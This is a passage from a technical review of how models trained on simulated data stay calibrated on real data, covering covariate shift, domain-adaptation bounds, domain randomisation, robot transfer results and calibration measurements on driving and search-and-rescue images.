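They also tested 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet and found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but a substantial amount for most networks on paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of the same objects. Recalibration did not remove it. One recalibrated network had good overall calibration on these images but was strongly overconfident on some and underconfident on others. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression adjust only the scores, so they can't separate two images with the same scores.

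In *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, Pampari and Ermon (2020) built an artificial case of pure covariate shift. They recalibrated a classifier on the original data, where 70–80% of the points with predicted probabilities between 0.7 and 0.8 were positive. In the shifted data, nearly all the points in that range were positive.

But covariate shift doesn't have to change calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) prove in *Expectation Consistency Loss* that calibration stays the same exactly when the average true probability at each confidence level is equal in the two datasets. In their example, the inputs are single numbers centred on −0.5 in one dataset and +0.5 in the other. The confidence and the true probability depend only on the number's absolute value, so the shift doesn't change calibration. The condition preserves bad calibration too. In the example, where the model's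 confidence is 0.75, the true probability is 0.5 in both datasets.

Pure covariate shift may also be uncommon with simulators. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) associates it with predicting effects from causes. With most simulators, the model has to predict causes from effects. The simulator picks a compound and calculates its pattern, and the model has to infer the compound from the pattern. If the noise or the frequency of compounds is different in real data, $p(y \mid x)$ usually changes as well. A change in a setting that the model receives as an input, such as the angle of a radar beam, is one of the clearer exceptions.

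### Where simulated examples are scarce

Training with log loss recovers the simulator's probabilities only when there are enough examples. If a pattern appears once in the training data, with label A, a network minimizes its training loss by giving A a probability of 1, even if the simulator would produce A only 70% of the time. *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training* (Laplante, Hikida and colleagues, 2026) reports that posterior networks trained on few simulations are often overconfident. Scarce data also fail to determine a single set of predictions. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) points out that many networks can fit the training data equally well and still make very different predictions on test data.

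Even a large training set can have few examples of some simulator settings. Schmitt and colleagues note that if the range of settings used for training is badly chosen, training may barely cover the ones that matter, even if the simulator is correct at the right setting. More simulations at the settings that matter would fix this, but wouldn't fix an error in the simulator itself.

### Far from the training data

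Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a common kind of network, confidence can approach 100% on inputs unlike anything in training. Each unit of a ReLU network outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The proof goes as follows:

1. As long as the same units stay switched on, each raw score is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, with one linear function per label in each.
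2. Multiply an input by an ever larger number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so this straight path can't leave one and come back to it. With finitely many regions, it must eventually stay in the last one.
3. In that region the gap between the highest score and any other grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the softmax probability of the top label approaches 1.

The proof needs only the mild condition that no two labels' scores have the same slopes in any region. With two labels and a gap between their scores that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, confidence is 73% after 2 units and 99.3% after 10. Temperature scaling can't prevent this, because a temperature of 5 only means that the input has to be five times as far away to reach the same confidence. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding a suitable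 extra class to the network does prevent arbitrarily high confidence.

Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, but networks were still overconfident within that range. Hein and colleagues brightened random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back to the valid range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the clipped images. The effect was weaker on unfamiliar natural pictures. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on its own test photographs and 80% on photographs of house numbers, which fit none of its labels.

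In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) dispute how typical this is. They argue that "far" in the theorem means scaled up, whereas in practice it usually means an unfamiliar kind of image. For such images, low confidence is a fairly good warning sign. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the network is less confident on the unfamiliar one 75% to 99% of the time, depending on the dataset and network. They attribute this to the later layers of a deep network, which respond to features that distinguish the training classes. Unfamiliar images contain fewer of these features, so the signals reaching the last layer are weaker, which lowers confidence in the same way as a higher temperature.

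Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a similar pattern across eight datasets. As inputs became less familiar, predictions moved towards the best constant guess, which for a classifier is the frequency of each label in the training data. They found exceptions, such as adversarial images, and could not say exactly when the pattern holds.

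A model's confidence can fall on unfamiliar data and still be too high. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports that most models are slightly overconfident on familiar data and become more overconfident as the data differ more from the training data. This is consistent with the drift Kang and colleagues observed if accuracy falls faster than confidence.

The filtering effect may also be weak when a model moves from simulated to real data. Pearce and colleagues traced most failures to unfamiliar images that produce the same last-layer features as familiar ones, rather than to extrapolation. A photograph of a satellite should share many features with a render of it, or the render would be useless for training. The network can therefore respond strongly to the photograph even when glare makes its answer wrong.

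### When reality is easier than the simulation

Real data can also be easier than simulated data. If the instrument in the earlier example had half the simulated noise instead of twice as much, the model would be underconfident, and its 90% intervals would cover 99.9% of true values.

The same thing happens to a classifier. Suppose two minerals are equally common, one gives readings scattered around +1 and the other around −1, and the simulated noise has a standard deviation of 1. The best rule is to predict the first mineral when the reading $x$ is positive and the second when it is negative. The correct confidence is $1/(1+e^{-2|x|})$. The table shows how a model that has learned this rule and confidence exactly performs on readings from various real instruments.

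| Real instrument | Accuracy | Average confidence | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As simulated | 84% | 84% | 0 |
| Half the noise | 98% | 85% | +13 |
| Twice the noise | 69% | 88% | −19 |
| Every reading doubled | 84% | 92% | −8 |
| Every reading 1 too high | 74% | 86% | −12 |

Doubling the noise *raises* the average confidence, because it produces more extreme readings, which in the simulator would have been clear cases.

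Underconfidence can also lead people to discard correct answers. Someone who acts only on answers with at least 80% confidence would discard 27% of the readings from the quieter instrument, although 92% of the discarded answers are right. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, because it ignores the sign of each gap. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) proposes a signed version, accuracy minus average confidence, which is shown in the last column of the table. It recommends reporting both versions, since positive and negative gaps can cancel in the signed one. Knowing the sign helps in choosing a remedy, because a method designed to reduce overconfidence may make underconfidence worse, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) warns.

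There is only indirect evidence that overly hard simulations cause underconfidence in practice. *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism* (2022) tested posterior networks on four tasks with a misspecified simulator, and methods that allowed for extra error between simulation and observation gave more cautious posteriors than the standard method. Training over a wide range of simulator settings can have a similar effect. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* describes how such caution can mislead. A model that is underconfident on familiar data can look better calibrated after a shift because the shift pushes it towards overconfidence, but the two errors offset each other at only one degree of difficulty.

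### Why accuracy can hold

If an instrument doubles every reading, confidence rises to 92% but accuracy stays at 84%, because the answer depends only on the reading's sign, which doubling doesn't change. A shift can also act like a temperature below 1. For example, if stronger contrast in real images doubles the raw scores from 4, 2 and 1 to 8, 4 and 2, the answer stays the same but its probability rises from 0.84 to 0.98.

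*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a study by Ovadia and colleagues, which found that in practice calibration got worse under shift even where accuracy partly survived. But accuracy is only sure to hold when the same class keeps the highest score after the distortion. The instrument that reads 1 too high pushes many readings of the second mineral above zero, and accuracy drops to 74%. When a class is much rarer in reality than in the simulator, correcting its probability from 0.8 to 0.31 can also change which label is most probable.

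Confidence can also still rank predictions correctly. For the instruments with too much or too little noise, and for the one that doubles every reading, readings further from zero still give answers that are both more confident and more likely to be right. Discarding the least confident predictions therefore still raises accuracy, as it did for the diffraction network, which reached 82% on the more confident half of its predictions.

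## When does simulation-only training transfer?

Only some distortions ruin a model's answers. Learning theory gives an upper limit on how far accuracy can fall on real data. The limit is often too loose to be a useful estimate, but its terms show what a simulator has to get right.

### A limit on the real error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived the standard result for models that answer yes or no. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the share of simulated inputs that a model $h$ gets wrong, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ the share of real inputs it gets wrong. Then, for every model in a class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all networks of one design,

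$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}} + \lambda.$$

The first term is the error in simulation. Anyone with the simulator can measure it on fresh examples and reduce it by training.

The term $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares simulated and real inputs without using labels. Any two models in the class disagree on some fraction of simulated inputs and some fraction of real ones, and the term is the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. If it is 0.1, two models that agree on every simulated input can disagree on at most 10% of real inputs.

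The last term, $\lambda$, is the smallest sum of simulated and real error that any single model in the class can achieve. Suppose a pattern comes from compound A in the simulator but from compound B in reality. Every model must then misidentify it either in the simulator or in reality, and if there are many such patterns, $\lambda$ is large.

To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the model that achieves $\lambda$. On real inputs, $h$ can be wrong only where $h^*$ is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on real inputs is at most their disagreement rate on simulated inputs plus $\tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$. On simulated inputs, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

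The divergence can be estimated using only unlabelled real measurements, by training a second classifier to tell simulated inputs from real ones. If this classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of an equal mix of the two, the estimated half-divergence is $1 - 2e$, which is 0 for a classifier that can only guess and 1 for one that is never wrong. The estimate is approximate because the exact value requires the best possible classifier of a particular kind, which is usually computationally infeasible to find. Measuring $\lambda$, however, usually requires at least some labelled real data (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020).

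For example, suppose a model is wrong on 3% of simulated inputs, $\lambda$ is 0.02, and the second classifier tells simulated inputs from real ones with 60% accuracy. The model's error on real inputs is then at most 0.03 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.25, or 25%. If the second classifier is 99% accurate, the limit rises to 103%. The model might still transfer well in that case, but the limit is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

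The bound also has nothing to do with confidence. Doubling a model's raw scores, for instance, changes none of the three terms.

### Inside and outside the simulated support

*When Does Training on synthetic data provably work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) makes a stronger assumption for yes-or-no problems, namely that $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in the simulator and in reality, so the only shift is covariate shift. Whether training provably transfers then depends on whether the real inputs lie inside the simulator's support.

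Suppose they do, and no kind of input is more than $M$ times as common in reality as in simulation. Let $\text{KL}(x)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence at input $x$, which is the model's expected log loss there minus the lowest loss possible. Reweighting the simulated inputs to match the real ones gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\text{KL}(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\!\left[\frac{p_{\text{real}}(x)}{p_{\text{sim}}(x)}\,\text{KL}(x)\right] \le M\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}[\text{KL}(x)].$$

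A model that has learned the simulator's probabilities well enough will therefore also give nearly correct probabilities on real data. If the average divergence is 0.001 in simulation and $M$ is 10, it is at most 0.01 in reality. Pinsker's inequality then limits the average error in the stated probability to $\sqrt{0.01/2}$, or about 7 percentage points. The calibration error can't be larger, because averaging over predictions with the same confidence can only cancel errors. The model's error rate is at most 14 percentage points above the lowest achievable.

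Odunlami and colleagues tested this case using points scattered over a disc as synthetic data and points from a ring inside the disc as real data. Networks trained on the disc learned almost as fast as networks trained on the ring. With few training points, though, the disc-trained networks' results varied much more from run to run, because sometimes hardly any points landed on the ring. The researchers recommend using far more synthetic examples than one would use real ones.

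The guarantee does not hold for real inputs outside the simulator's support. If a renderer produced only even pixel values and a camera produced only odd ones, a person couldn't tell the images apart, but no photograph would be in the renderer's support. A flexible enough network could be right on every render and wrong on every photograph, and more renders would not reveal the errors because none would contain an odd pixel value. Odunlami and colleagues prove that such a network exists whenever the class of models is flexible enough, however small the average distance between simulated and real inputs, but they don't claim that ordinary training would find it.

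Limiting how steeply the model's raw score can change restores a guarantee for its answers. Suppose a network correctly answers "yes" on a simulated input with a score of 2, and its score can change by at most 4 per unit of distance. The score then stays positive for any input less than 0.5 away. If the true log-odds also change too slowly to become negative within that distance, "yes" remains the best answer there. The model's excess error on real data is at most the share of real inputs that fall outside every such region around a correctly answered simulated input.

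The same argument allows large errors in confidence. Within that distance of 0.5, the score can fall almost to 0 or rise almost to 4, so a confidence of 88% can become anything from 50% to 98%. The paper also gives a bound on the probabilities. This bound grows with the steepness and with the average distance between simulated and real inputs, but the paper describes the steps behind it as very pessimistic.

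### What happened with generated images

To see which case applies in practice, Odunlami and colleagues started with 10,400 real photographs of four kinds of big cat and four kinds of bear. They captioned each photograph with a vision-language model, then used the captions to produce 32,200 synthetic counterparts with four image generators.

A classifier could tell the real images from the synthetic ones almost perfectly, although many of the synthetic images looked photorealistic. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the supports of the two image distributions barely overlap. The team then trained a network to fail on real images by giving it synthetic images with correct labels and real images with inverted ones. In the most extreme case, the network was wrong on 0.5% of synthetic images and 99.25% of real ones, so testing it only on synthetic images would not have revealed the problem.

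That network needed real images with false labels, so it shows what is possible rather than what is likely. The team also trained 90 networks of 14 types in the ordinary way, using only synthetic images. Networks with lower error on synthetic images generally had lower error on real ones. For one image generator, a linear fit on synthetic error explained 92% of the variation in real error. A correlation this strong helps in choosing between networks, but real error can still be much higher than synthetic error.

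Neither theory predicts this success. If a classifier can separate the two kinds of images almost perfectly, the divergence term for comparably flexible models is close to its maximum, and the density-ratio guarantee doesn't apply. Odunlami and colleagues attribute the transfer to tendencies built into neural networks and their training, but don't explain why these tendencies work so well.

### How domain randomisation works

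One way to get real inputs inside the support is to make the support larger. *Domain randomisation* varies the simulator's settings widely during training so that reality may fall within the range. It usually works as follows:

1. Build a simulator and adjust it to resemble the real set-up. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes this as the usual first step, since it helps the ranges chosen later to cover reality.
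2. List the settings that are uncertain or should not affect the answer, such as friction or lighting, and choose a range for each.
3. For each training example, draw a value for every setting, run the simulator and save the input with its label.
4. Train one model on all the examples without giving it the values drawn.
5. Test the model on real measurements without further training.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained networks only on simulated images to locate geometric objects on a table from a single webcam image. They randomised the simulated scenes instead of trying to make them realistic. They covered every surface with random plain colours, gradients or checks, added up to ten distracting objects, and varied the lights. They also moved the camera within a box of 10 × 5 × 10 cm and turned it by up to 0.1 radians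 in each direction. The networks' average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. They were still accurate enough on real images for a robot to grasp objects in clutter.

Choosing the ranges for randomized simulation parameters by hand is guesswork. In 2019, OpenAI automated the choice for a robot hand that manipulated a Rubik's cube, starting with narrow ranges and widening them as the control program succeeded.

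Engineers now put more work into the simulator itself. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) outlines a procedure in which they make the simulation as close to reality as possible, train with methods that tolerate the remaining differences, test on the real robot, and then adjust the simulator and retrain. To improve the simulator, they estimate masses, delays and friction from recorded motion, or train a network to correct its predictions. Some use real data to choose the ranges over which the simulator's settings vary during training, for example by computing a posterior over those settings and sampling from it.

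Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, rebuilt a real room from smartphone images before training a humanoid robot in simulation. They varied the layout only modestly, in one task moving the robot's starting point by up to 15 cm in each direction and the objects on the table by up to 2.5 cm. This still counts as zero-shot transfer, but it requires access to the real site.

### What a randomised model learns

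Let $\xi$ stand for all the settings that the simulator draws at random. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) writes domain randomisation as ordinary supervised learning with the loss averaged over these settings as well as over the examples. The training data therefore come from a mixture,

$$p(x, y) = \int p(x, y \mid \xi)\,p(\xi)\,d\xi.$$

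Log loss leads a model towards the $p(y \mid x)$ of its training data, which here means the mixture. Dividing by $p(x)$ and applying Bayes' rule to $\xi$ gives

$$p(y \mid x) = \int p(y \mid x, \xi)\,\frac{p(x \mid \xi)\,p(\xi)}{p(x)}\,d\xi = \int p(y \mid x, \xi)\,p(\xi \mid x)\,d\xi.$$

In effect, an ideally trained model averages the correct probabilities over the settings that could have produced the input. The model is calibrated if the settings vary from case to case as they did in training. But a real instrument has only one setting, $\xi^*$, and the correct probability for it is $p(y \mid x, \xi^*)$.

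Suppose an instrument's noise has a standard deviation of either 1 or 2, and the simulator uses each half of the time. The model gets a single reading of a quantity that could lie anywhere in a wide range, so the reading gives no information about the noise. For 90% coverage over the mixture, the half-width $c$ of the interval must satisfy

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(|Z| < c) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(|Z| < c/2) = 0.9,$$

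where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The solution is $c \approx 2.6$. The table compares this model with one whose simulator always sets the noise to 1, the kind of noise mismatch described earlier.

| Real noise | Coverage, trained at 1 only (±1.6) | Coverage, trained at 1 and 2 (±2.6) | Correct 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% | ±1.6 |
| 2 | 59% | 81% | ±3.3 |
| 3 | 42% | 62% | ±4.9 |

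The randomised model covers 90% on average over the two noise levels it trained on, but not at either one. Its intervals are too wide for a laboratory with the quieter instrument and too narrow for one with the noisier instrument. If the true noise is 3, which is outside the training range, coverage drops to 62%. This is still better than the 42% coverage of the model trained at a single noise level.

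One way to remove this problem is to give the model an input that reveals the setting. If the instrument takes many readings of the same quantity, their scatter shows whether the noise is 1 or 2, and the model can give the right interval for each. But if the true noise were 3, the model would settle on 2, the closest value in its training data, and coverage would be about 73%. Robot control programs with a memory can also benefit from this kind of input, since a robot's recent movements carry information about its friction and weight.

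The other is a setting that doesn't affect the relation between input and label. The colour of a table, for instance, is usually irrelevant to locating a clearly visible object. A setting can affect this relation even if it is independent of the label. The noise level in the example is independent of the quantity being measured, but it still determines how wide the interval should be.

Randomisation can therefore bring real inputs inside the training support without making the simulator's $p(y \mid x)$ correct, and the guarantee of Odunlami and colleagues requires both. Networks trained on random artificial tables average in the same way, but over entire made-up processes instead of a few simulator settings.

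### When the ranges are too wide

Wide ranges are more likely to cover reality, but they make predictions less precise. If the simulator in the example used noise of 1 or 10 with equal probability, the model's 90% interval would be about ±12.8. For an instrument whose noise is really 1, that is nearly eight times as wide as necessary. The interval would almost always contain the true value, but could be too wide to inform a decision. More training wouldn't narrow it, because ±12.8 is the correct interval for the mixture.

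Wide ranges also spread the training examples thinly. Suppose a simulator has ten settings and each range is twice as wide as it needs to be. If the simulator draws each setting evenly and independently, only one example in 1,024 has all ten settings within the needed ranges. In the density-ratio bound, $M$ could then be about 1,000. Generating more examples can make up for this thinner coverage, though not for the loss of precision, but the number needed grows quickly with the number of settings.

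Training on a wider range of noise levels does not make up for a fault that the simulator has no setting for. In the diffraction study, training on varied noise did not prepare the denoiser for displaced peaks.

Aljalbout and colleagues give no figures for what overly wide ranges cost in robotics, so the size of the problem there is unclear.

### Robots in simulation and reality

In *UniBYD*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained robot hands with two, three and five fingers to handle objects. The control programs learned by trial and error in simulation, guided by recordings of human hands, and then ran on real hands without further training. Yang and colleagues had their humanoid walk to a table, pick up a banana and put it in a basket. They fine-tuned one copy of a pretrained robot model on 100 simulated demonstrations of this task and, for comparison, another on 100 real ones.

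| Robot | Training on the task | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-fingered hand (Tian and colleagues) | Simulated | 78% | 26 of 50 (52%) |
| Three-fingered hand | Simulated | 72% | 32 of 50 (64%) |
| Five-fingered hand | Simulated | 86% | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Humanoid (Yang and colleagues) | Simulated | 39 of 100 (39%) | 7 of 20 (35%) |
| Humanoid | Real | 31 of 100 (31%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

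Success rates fell by 8 to 26 percentage points from simulation to reality, depending on the hand. Tian and colleagues call the drop slight, but the two-fingered hand's drop seems too large for that description. These differences are only a rough measure of the gap, because the simulated figures are averages over eight or nine kinds of benchmark task per hand, and the real tasks may have been easier or harder. With 50 real attempts, chance alone could explain the drop for the three-fingered hand. Collisions between the hand and the object were the most common failure, occurring in 19% of all real attempts.

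The humanoid trained in simulation did better than the one trained on real demonstrations when both were tested in simulation, but worse when they were tested in reality. Yang and colleagues conclude that similar success rates in simulation and reality don't guarantee the same ranking of policies (a *policy* is the program that chooses a robot's actions). Their conclusion is sensible, but this reversal is weak evidence for it because the two policies differed by only one success in 20 real attempts.

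Simulation's main advantage was the amount of data it could supply. Averaged over three tasks, the real success rate was 43.3% with 100 simulated demonstrations per task, 46.7% with 100 real ones, and 66.7% with 800 simulated ones. The team also moved the robot's starting point, the objects and their destinations, and in some trials used a different object and goal. A policy trained on simulations that included these changes succeeded in 69 of 100 attempts, compared with 23 for the policy trained on real demonstrations of the original arrangement. The real demonstrations didn't cover the new arrangements, so this comparison mostly measures the value of coverage.

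The appearance of the training images also affected transfer. Trained on 100 simulated demonstrations, the humanoid completed the banana task in 7 of 20 real attempts when its training images had backgrounds reconstructed from photographs, but only 3 of 20 when they came from a conventional 3D model. Most of the difference was in picking up the banana. Walking to the table worked nearly every time with either kind of image.

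### Where the gap comes from

Aljalbout and colleagues divide the sources of the gap in robotics into four groups:

- **Dynamics:** Simulators often treat robots and objects as perfectly rigid and simplify friction and contact. They rarely model batteries, although a motor has less force available when the voltage drops.
- **Perception:** Simulated cameras may leave out lens flare and other distortions, and simulated noise is often simpler than real noise, which can depend on motion, temperature and the surface in view.
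- **Actuation:** Simulated motors often respond instantly. Real ones respond late, have play in their gears, and may receive commands through filters that the manufacturer doesn't disclose.
- **System design:** Real robots lose messages and have safety mechanisms that interrupt movements, and simulations often include neither.

Randomisation can cover delays, masses and lighting if the simulator has settings for them. If the simulator doesn't represent wear or heat at all, it is misspecified, and widening its randomisation ranges won't cover those effects.

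Aljalbout and colleagues also separate the *reality gap*, the difference between the simulated and real environments, from the *performance gap*, the difference in how well one policy does in each. A policy that is robust to the differences between environments can have a small performance gap despite a large reality gap. A robot can also often correct its own errors. If its hand stops a centimetre short, the next camera image may show this and the policy can move the hand again. A classifier that gets a single diffraction pattern can't correct its errors this way, so success with robots doesn't automatically carry over to measurement.

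A policy may learn to exploit a mistake in the simulator, such as unrealistic friction, and then perform very well in simulation but fail on the real robot.

### Success is not calibration

Success rates show whether behaviour transfers, but not whether confidence is calibrated, because they don't involve any stated probability. Two robots might each complete 35% of their attempts, even though one predicts a 35% chance of success before each attempt and the other predicts 90%. Only the first is calibrated, and the second's predictions would mislead someone deciding whether to let it handle something fragile.

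The survey by Aljalbout and colleagues lists many ways to evaluate transfer, including success rates, accumulated rewards, image similarity and the correlation between simulated and real performance. None of them measures calibration. One could treat the success rate in simulation as a forecast, which for the two-fingered hand would have been 78% against an actual 52%. But this gives every attempt the same probability, so it can't identify the attempts most likely to fail. To test a policy's own confidence, researchers would need the policy to output a probability of success before each real attempt, and they would need enough attempts to compare those probabilities with the outcomes.

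## Are simulation-trained image models well calibrated on real images?

Robot policies rarely output a probability of success, but image classifiers output one with every prediction, so researchers can check their calibration directly on labelled photographs. Few have done this for models trained only on synthetic images. In the measured cases, calibration error on real images ranges from nearly the same as that of a comparable model trained on photographs to four times as high.

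### Driving scenes

A network for *semantic segmentation* gives every pixel of an image a class, such as road, car or pedestrian, with a probability. Synthetic images are especially attractive for training these networks because people have to label real photographs pixel by pixel.

Li and colleagues trained networks on 24,966 images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V* and on 9,400 images from SYNTHIA, a rendered city. They tested these networks, with no further training, on Cityscapes, a collection of real street photographs taken in clear weather. For comparison, they trained networks on labelled Cityscapes photographs.

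ECE was calculated separately for each class and then averaged over the classes. Suppose road fills 95% of the pixels and has an ECE of 0.02, while cyclists fill 5% and have an ECE of 0.40. Weighting by pixels gives an average of 0.04, while weighting the classes equally gives 0.21. Equal weighting prevents large classes from hiding poor calibration on small ones, which matters when the small classes are people, but it makes the figures hard to compare with ordinary ECEs in other studies.

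| Network | Trained on the game | Trained on SYNTHIA | Trained on real streets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV2 (convolutional) | 0.294 | 0.364 | 0.093 |
| Transformer, DAFormer set-up | 0.210 | 0.271 | 0.063 |
| Transformer, MIC set-up | 0.181 | 0.236 | 0.059 |

The transformers, a newer design, were better calibrated than the convolutional network, whether they were trained on simulated or real images. Training on the game roughly tripled the ECE for all three networks. Training on SYNTHIA roughly quadrupled it, but that comparison is less exact because the SYNTHIA figures cover only 16 classes. The real-trained figures probably cover more, since Li and colleagues use the same ones for the comparison with the game.

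On real streets, the convolutional network trained on SYNTHIA had a log loss of 3.37, worse than the 2.77 it would have scored by giving all 16 classes equal probability. Its Brier score of 0.89 was slightly better than the 0.94 for equal probabilities. The network had learned something useful about real streets, but it made enough confident mistakes to lose that advantage under log loss.

A network trained only on photographs can be as badly calibrated as one trained on synthetic images if its training photographs differ enough from the ones it is used on. Li and colleagues also trained networks on the clear-weather photographs and tested them on ACDC, a set of photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. Their ECEs were 0.443, 0.327 and 0.258, compared with 0.184, 0.126 and 0.088 for networks trained on bad-weather photographs. The increase, between 0.17 and 0.26, is about the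 same as the increase from training on SYNTHIA instead of photographs of real streets.

### A search-and-rescue arena

*Assessing Calibration and Conformal Coverage of SAR Perception Models under Sim-to-Real Shift* (Argüello Ron, Cruz Ulloa and colleagues, 2026) studies two models meant for search-and-rescue robots. The study uses 1,240 images of a mock disaster arena, some rendered in a simulator and the rest photographed in a physical copy of the arena.

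The paper does not say whether either model was trained on renders, photographs or both. One had been trained for an earlier terrain recognition project, and the other on a search-and-rescue dataset with nine classes. Both the rendered and the photographed arena images include a training portion, so neither model is a confirmed case of zero-shot transfer. The study is still useful for testing whether a correction fitted on simulated images works on real ones.

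The patch classifier, a brain-inspired network called BCPNN, labels each 64 × 64 pixel patch as ground, grass, gravel or wood. Its accuracy fell from 60.4% on simulated patches to 58.1% on real ones, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.385 to 0.403.

These ECEs are high because the classifier gave nearly every prediction a confidence close to 100%. Its accuracy was below its confidence at every confidence level, so its average confidence is the sum of its accuracy and ECE, about 99% on simulated patches and 98% on real ones. Because confidence barely changed, ECE could rise only about as much as accuracy fell, which was 2.3 percentage points from simulated to real patches.

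Even that small rise may be due to chance. The team resampled the test set with replacement 10,000 times and recalculated the ECE each time. When they resampled individual patches, the 95% interval for the change ran from +0.005 to +0.032. But patches from one image share the same light and often the same stretch of ground, so the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. When the team resampled whole images, of which there were only 52 simulated and 72 real, the interval ran from −0.022 to +0.059, which is consistent with no change and also with a rise three times the one observed.

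The segmenter, YOLOv8m-seg, outlines regions and labels the pixels inside them. It seemed to do far better on real images, where its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 98.5% and its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.035.

However, the segmenter labelled 6% of the pixels in simulated images and only 1% in real ones, even with a confidence threshold of 0.001. A robot using it would have no terrain label for 99% of a real scene. Accuracy and ECE count only labelled pixels whose true terrain was grass, gravel or wood, which is about 218,000 pixels, or 0.3% of the real test images. On those pixels, the segmenter was nearly always confident and nearly always right.

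With the diffraction network, the researchers chose how many low-confidence patterns to leave out, but here the detector's threshold determined how much was left out. Neither accuracy nor ECE measures this amount, and Argüello Ron and colleagues recommend always reporting the share of the image that a model labels. Measuring this share doesn't require labels for the real images, so a user with unlabelled photographs would have noticed the drop from 6% to 1%.

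### Corrections fitted in the simulated arena

The team then fitted three corrections on simulated images that were in neither test set and applied them unchanged to the simulated and real test images.

| Model | Correction | Accuracy, simulated | ECE, simulated | Accuracy, real | ECE, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch classifier | None | 60.4% | 0.385 | 58.1% | 0.403 |
| | Temperature | 60.4% | 0.055 | 58.1% | 0.067 |
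| | Platt | 68.5% | 0.046 | 65.0% | 0.073 |
| | Isotonic | 68.9% | 0.044 | 66.7% | 0.071 |
| Segmenter | None | 54.0% | 0.448 | 98.5% | 0.035 |
| | Temperature | 54.0% | 0.201 | 98.5% | 0.642 |
| | Platt | 56.6% | 0.301 | 98.5% | 0.245 |
| | Isotonic | 57.0% | 0.301 | 98.5% | 0.248 |

All three corrections worked for the patch classifier. When it was almost certain, it was right about 60% of the time in simulation and 58% of the time on real patches, so corrections fitted in simulation lowered its confidence by nearly the right amount for real patches. Platt scaling and isotonic regression also raised accuracy, because the team fitted a separate curve for each class, and separate curves can change which class has the highest probability.

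The corrected confidences are not necessarily useful, though. Giving every real patch a confidence of 0.604, the classifier's accuracy in simulation, would have produced an ECE of 0.023, lower than any of the corrections achieved.

The segmenter's corrections failed because the relation between its confidence and its accuracy differed between simulated and real images. In simulation, it was wrong on nearly half of the pixels that counted, and the fitted temperature of 19 made its probabilities much more even. On real images, its calibration error was small before temperature scaling. The same temperature lowered its average confidence there to about 34%, which was extremely underconfident because 98.5% of its labels were right.

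Temperature scaling more than halved the segmenter's ECE on simulated images, so this failure would have shown up in tests on labelled real images but not in tests on simulated ones.

### Conformal prediction in the arena

Argüello Ron and colleagues also built prediction sets for the patch classifier, using a score called *adaptive prediction sets*. To score a held-out patch, they ranked the labels from most to least probable and added up the probabilities until they reached the true label. They set the threshold at a high percentile of these totals. The set for a new patch contained every label whose running total stayed within the threshold.

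The classifier usually puts almost all of its probability on one label, so the running total is close to 1 from the start. Of the 16,673 held-out scores, 87% were within one ten-millionth of 1. The threshold was therefore 1 for every coverage target the team tried, and since no running total can exceed 1, every set contained all five labels (the four terrains and a background class). Coverage was 100% on both simulated and real patches, but the sets were uninformative. Giving more weight to simulated images that resemble the real ones didn't help, because most of the scores were still practically identical.

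Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 12 beforehand spread the totals out. With a 90% target, the sets held about four labels and covered 86% of simulated patches and 93% of real ones. They were still useless, because the test patches never show the background class, so a fixed list of the four terrains would have been the same size and covered every patch. The sets were more informative with an 80% target. They averaged about 2.5 labels and covered 79% of both simulated and real patches, whereas random sets of the same average size drawn from the four terrains would cover about 63%.

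Adaptive conformal inference came within one percentage point of every target, but it needs a stream of real labels to keep adjusting its threshold.

### Training on generated images

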